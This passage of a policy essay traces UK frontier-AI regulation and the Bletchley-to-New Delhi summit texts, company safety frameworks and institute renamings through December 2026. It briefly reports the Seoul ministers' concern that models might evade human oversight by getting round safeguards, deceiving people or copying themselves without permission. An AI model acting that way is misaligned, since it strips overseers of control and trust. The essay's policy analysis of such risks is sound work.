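The Labour Party took that view in opposition. Peter Kyle, its technology spokesman, called for binding rules on frontier developers in 2023. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won, and Kyle became technology secretary. A year later, Ritchie and colleagues noted that the government had not yet delivered this regulation.

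*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that by October 2026, under a new Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, ministers were still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days after that article, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said "We will legislate wherever necessary" in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), but also said that no country could meet these challenges alone.

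A narrower measure followed on 19 October, when the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent a repeat, with detailed rules to come after consultation. A more hostile account, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), says it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Even on that reading, the amendment falls well short of the frontier AI law that Labour had promised.

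On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected such a law. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models, and that no single country could pass such a law on its own. Constantin reports that Reynolds also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, although the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just called for such testing to become the norm. Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

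The worry about access is reasonable. Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain has neither America's direct influence over the industry nor the EU's power to shape markets. California is home to many of the companies and the EU is a huge market, so their laws don't prove that Britain could do the same. But the worry applies mainly to compulsory testing before release, which could delay a product. Requiring incident reports would be a much smaller burden on companies that must already submit them to California and the EU.

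The declaration left the rules to each country's "national circumstances". Three years later Reynolds, the host country's business secretary, says that no country can make them alone, which hands the task back to the governments as a group. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The committee is also taking evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it wants Britain to pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency.

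## What the summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi kept, added and dropped

After Bletchley Park, the governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026, and issued a new text each time. The table traces three of the declaration's ideas through those texts: that frontier AI could do severe harm, that its developers have a special responsibility, and that governments should study the risks together.

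| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe risk | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks", with examples | Only risks to "information integrity" | None |
| Developers | "particularly strong responsibility" | "particular responsibility" | A note of earlier voluntary commitments | "industry-led voluntary measures" |
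| Joint science | A research network on frontier AI safety | More reports on AI risk | A UN scientific panel | A network for using AI in science |
| Countries | 28 | 27 | 58 | 90 |
| US, UK and China | All three | US and UK | China | All three |

### Seoul: more detail on the dangers

Like Bletchley, the Seoul summit had two tiers. On 21 May, leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed a short general text, reproduced by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The same ten countries had backed the testing agreement at Bletchley Park. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), the closest thing to a successor to the Bletchley Declaration.

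The ministers in Seoul were much more specific about what a dangerous model might do. It might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. It might also "evade human oversight" by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The Bletchley Declaration had referred more vaguely to "issues of control". The ministers were concerned about a model's "propensity" to evade oversight as well as its ability to do so.

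The ministers weakened the declaration's wording by replacing "catastrophic" with "severe", and no later summit text contains the word "catastrophic". They also left out cyberattacks, one of the two areas that most concerned the governments at Bletchley and the one with the strongest evidence of harm by late 2026.

The main addition was the threshold, a level at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. The ministers planned to identify such thresholds with companies and researchers, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

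Brazil, China and Ireland are not on the Seoul list, while Mexico and New Zealand are new. China's absence may partly explain why the text became sharper, but India and Saudi Arabia stayed, and Chinese officials were addressing the subject at home. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes official Chinese guidance, first drafted four months after Seoul, that covers both weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control.

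### What the companies promised, and how many delivered

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The commitments go well beyond anything in the declaration. The UK government's official page for them is *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

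Each company agreed to assess the risks of its models before release, to set thresholds beyond which the danger would be "intolerable", and to explain what it would do if a model reached one. If it could not keep the risk below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. The law firm Freshfields notes that the companies also agreed to publish details of their thresholds before the Paris summit. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so it could set lax ones and still meet its commitments.

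The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check. Zhang and colleagues report that 12 of the 20 companies had done so by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight, which are 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, IBM and Samsung. The first three are Chinese, and Inflection AI and Mistral AI had both backed the Bletchley testing agreement. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on its devices.

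*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the twelve frameworks and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to judge whether the company had kept them. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54%, three times the median.

The promise to stop matters most, but in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. The company cited a collective action problem, roughly that pausing alone does little good if its rivals carry on. This is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic agreed to in Seoul. The policy director of METR, which had helped write the company's original policy, feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually and nobody reaches a point where they have to stop.

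That original policy dates from September 2023, two months before Bletchley, so the declaration did not start the practice. British ministers encouraged other companies to follow before the summit, and in Seoul companies publicly promised to do so by a deadline. The declaration contributed, at most, the principle that developers have a special responsibility. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) adds that the EU's code of practice built on the commitments companies made at the summits.

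### Paris: thanks for the earlier work

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. The closing statement (2025) commended Bletchley and Seoul as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and noted the companies' commitments, but added very little of its own on AI safety. The governments' priorities were access to AI, jobs, energy use, market concentration and help for developing countries.

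The Paris statement does not include the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then. It also does not mention the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition had come out the month before so that governments could use it at the summit. The governments did support a scientific panel at the UN.

China endorsed the statement, along with 57 other countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Six of the 28 Bletchley countries are not on the list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a Washington think tank, writes that the British and Americans thought the text would slow innovation and did too little on security. The first objection was mainly American and the second British.

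In a speech setting out the American view, Vice President JD Vance attacked Europe's "excessive regulation", warned against working with China and dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". The statement contained so little about safety, though, that Washington's main objection was more likely to the passages on market concentration and UN-led governance. Britain, one of the two countries that launched the safety institutes, stayed out partly because it found the statement too weak, saying that the text was not practical enough about global governance and avoided the harder questions of national security.

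### New Delhi: almost everyone, and no "risk"

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series to be held in the Global South. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), dated 19 February, uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". In the closest passage, a paragraph on "secure and trusted AI", the governments called it important to understand "potential security aspects".

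This text gives developers no special responsibility. The governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", and the companies made separate promises in New Delhi. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes those promises as fairly mild. Companies would share anonymised findings on how people use AI and test their models in more languages.

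The third idea changed the most. At Bletchley, the governments wanted a network of scientists to study the dangers of AI. In New Delhi, they took note of a network of scientific institutions that would use AI in their research to speed up AI adoption.

The official list of endorsers has 92 entries, though press counts vary: 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The countries include the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and Iran. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing.

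Washington accepted the New Delhi declaration a year after refusing the one in Paris. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) points to the declaration's many references to voluntary and non-binding frameworks as a reason. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his country "totally" rejected global governance of AI, and the declaration contained none. The declaration also suited the delegation's aim of selling chips, cloud services and models to countries that wanted AI of their own.

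### Did the summits abandon safety, or widen the agenda?

Bologa writes that the world of Bletchley "has vanished" and that governments now treat AI as an economic asset to win. IAPS notes an awkward contrast in New Delhi, where Sam Altman of OpenAI said early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away while governments agreed a text that did not mention frontier AI. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, also see a move away from safety and governance, which they trace to Paris. They partly blame corporate influence, since chief executives had the main stage while civil society groups were largely shut out of the main discussions.

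Others think Bletchley was the exception. It had about 100 participants and a narrow subject chosen by a rich country, while New Delhi drew 300,000 people by one count and 600,000 by another. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* argues that debates on AI safety often ignore harms already common in the region, such as targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections. Brookings adds that much of the world wants AI and fears being left out. A government with few data centres and no frontier developer has good reason to care more about cheap computing power than about thresholds for models made in California.

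This criticism of Bletchley is fair, but New Delhi did more than widen the agenda. It dropped frontier risk, whereas ministers in Seoul had covered safety alongside innovation and inclusion. The New Delhi declaration also leaves out everyday harms that had a place at Bletchley, with no mention of bias, discrimination, privacy or human rights. Research ICT Africa welcomed the broader participation but found the commitments "minimal and operationally thin". The summits moved from risks of every kind to access and growth, to the disadvantage of both people who worry about discrimination and people who worry about catastrophe.

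This was easy because the series has no permanent staff or fixed agenda, and each host picks the subject. Velasco and colleagues, including Bengio, saw the problem before the Paris summit and proposed two tracks. A core group of countries and companies would work on governing the most advanced AI, and a larger group would discuss how to use AI in the public interest. That would have answered most of the complaints on both sides.

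### The scientific report and the safety institutes

The summits' institutions have lasted better than their language. Bengio's team published an interim version of the International AI Safety Report for Seoul, a full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026, which he presented in New Delhi. The second edition covers AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and "if-then" commitments, in which a company decides in advance what safeguards a dangerous ability would require. According to Brookings, it also openly describes the tests for such abilities as immature.

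The report came out of the wider Bletchley summit rather than the declaration, though it serves the declaration's aim of a shared scientific understanding. The UN's scientific panel came instead from the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024.

The network of AI safety institutes began with a Statement of Intent that the ten countries and the EU attached to the Seoul Declaration. The Statement of Intent cites the Bletchley testing statement but does not mention the Bletchley Declaration. This is good evidence that the network, like the institutes themselves, grew out of the wider summit. Several of the institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names.

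| Body | First name | Later names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British institute | AI Safety Institute (2023) | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| American institute | AI Safety Institute (2023) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (October 2026) |
| Network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) |

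In Britain, observers took the new name as a sign that the institute would leave subjects such as biased algorithms to others. The American change went further. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, and also told the centre to resist foreign rules that burden American companies. The latest American name is probably less significant. It follows President Trump's campaign to call AI "Super Intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a cabinet secretary promoting the term.

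The network's purpose has narrowed from the science of AI safety to measuring and testing advanced AI. This is less ambitious, but testing was always most of the work. In July 2025 its members jointly tested whether AI agents leak sensitive information or create security problems. Australia announced a new institute that November and kept "safety" in its name.

### The position in December 2026

The summits now compete with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first held in July 2026. The dialogue also grew out of the Global Digital Compact, not directly out of Bletchley. Switzerland will host the next summit in the original series in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Alanoca and Okolo want the organisers to give civil society a part in setting the agenda and to help with costs, since Geneva is one of the most expensive cities in the world.

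Britain has meanwhile returned to the subject in two other ways. In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI companies and others to Dumfries House in Scotland. The resulting principles, published on 4 December, call for "prudence at the frontier" and human accountability, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). Ditchley, which runs private policy conferences, led the drafting and says the principles do not prescribe a regulatory system. It is unclear what the companies have committed to. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others signed, whereas Ditchley says only that people from these companies contributed.

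The second route is the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree on one principle, that humans always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants a G20 deal in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), which also quotes the AI Security Institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work on more powerful systems.

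EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) calls the proposed deal the Manchester Compact and says it includes human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. These measures would be much more concrete than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. Ministers said in a written answer, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that they will give full details of their G20 priorities only after the group's Miami summit.

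Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of AI, but warns that Britain needs the backing of the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, and each has endorsed three of the four summit texts. But they endorsed the same text only at Bletchley and in New Delhi, and of those two texts only the Bletchley one mentioned severe harm. In New Delhi the Chinese delegation was still asking for more global governance of AI, which the Americans had just rejected.
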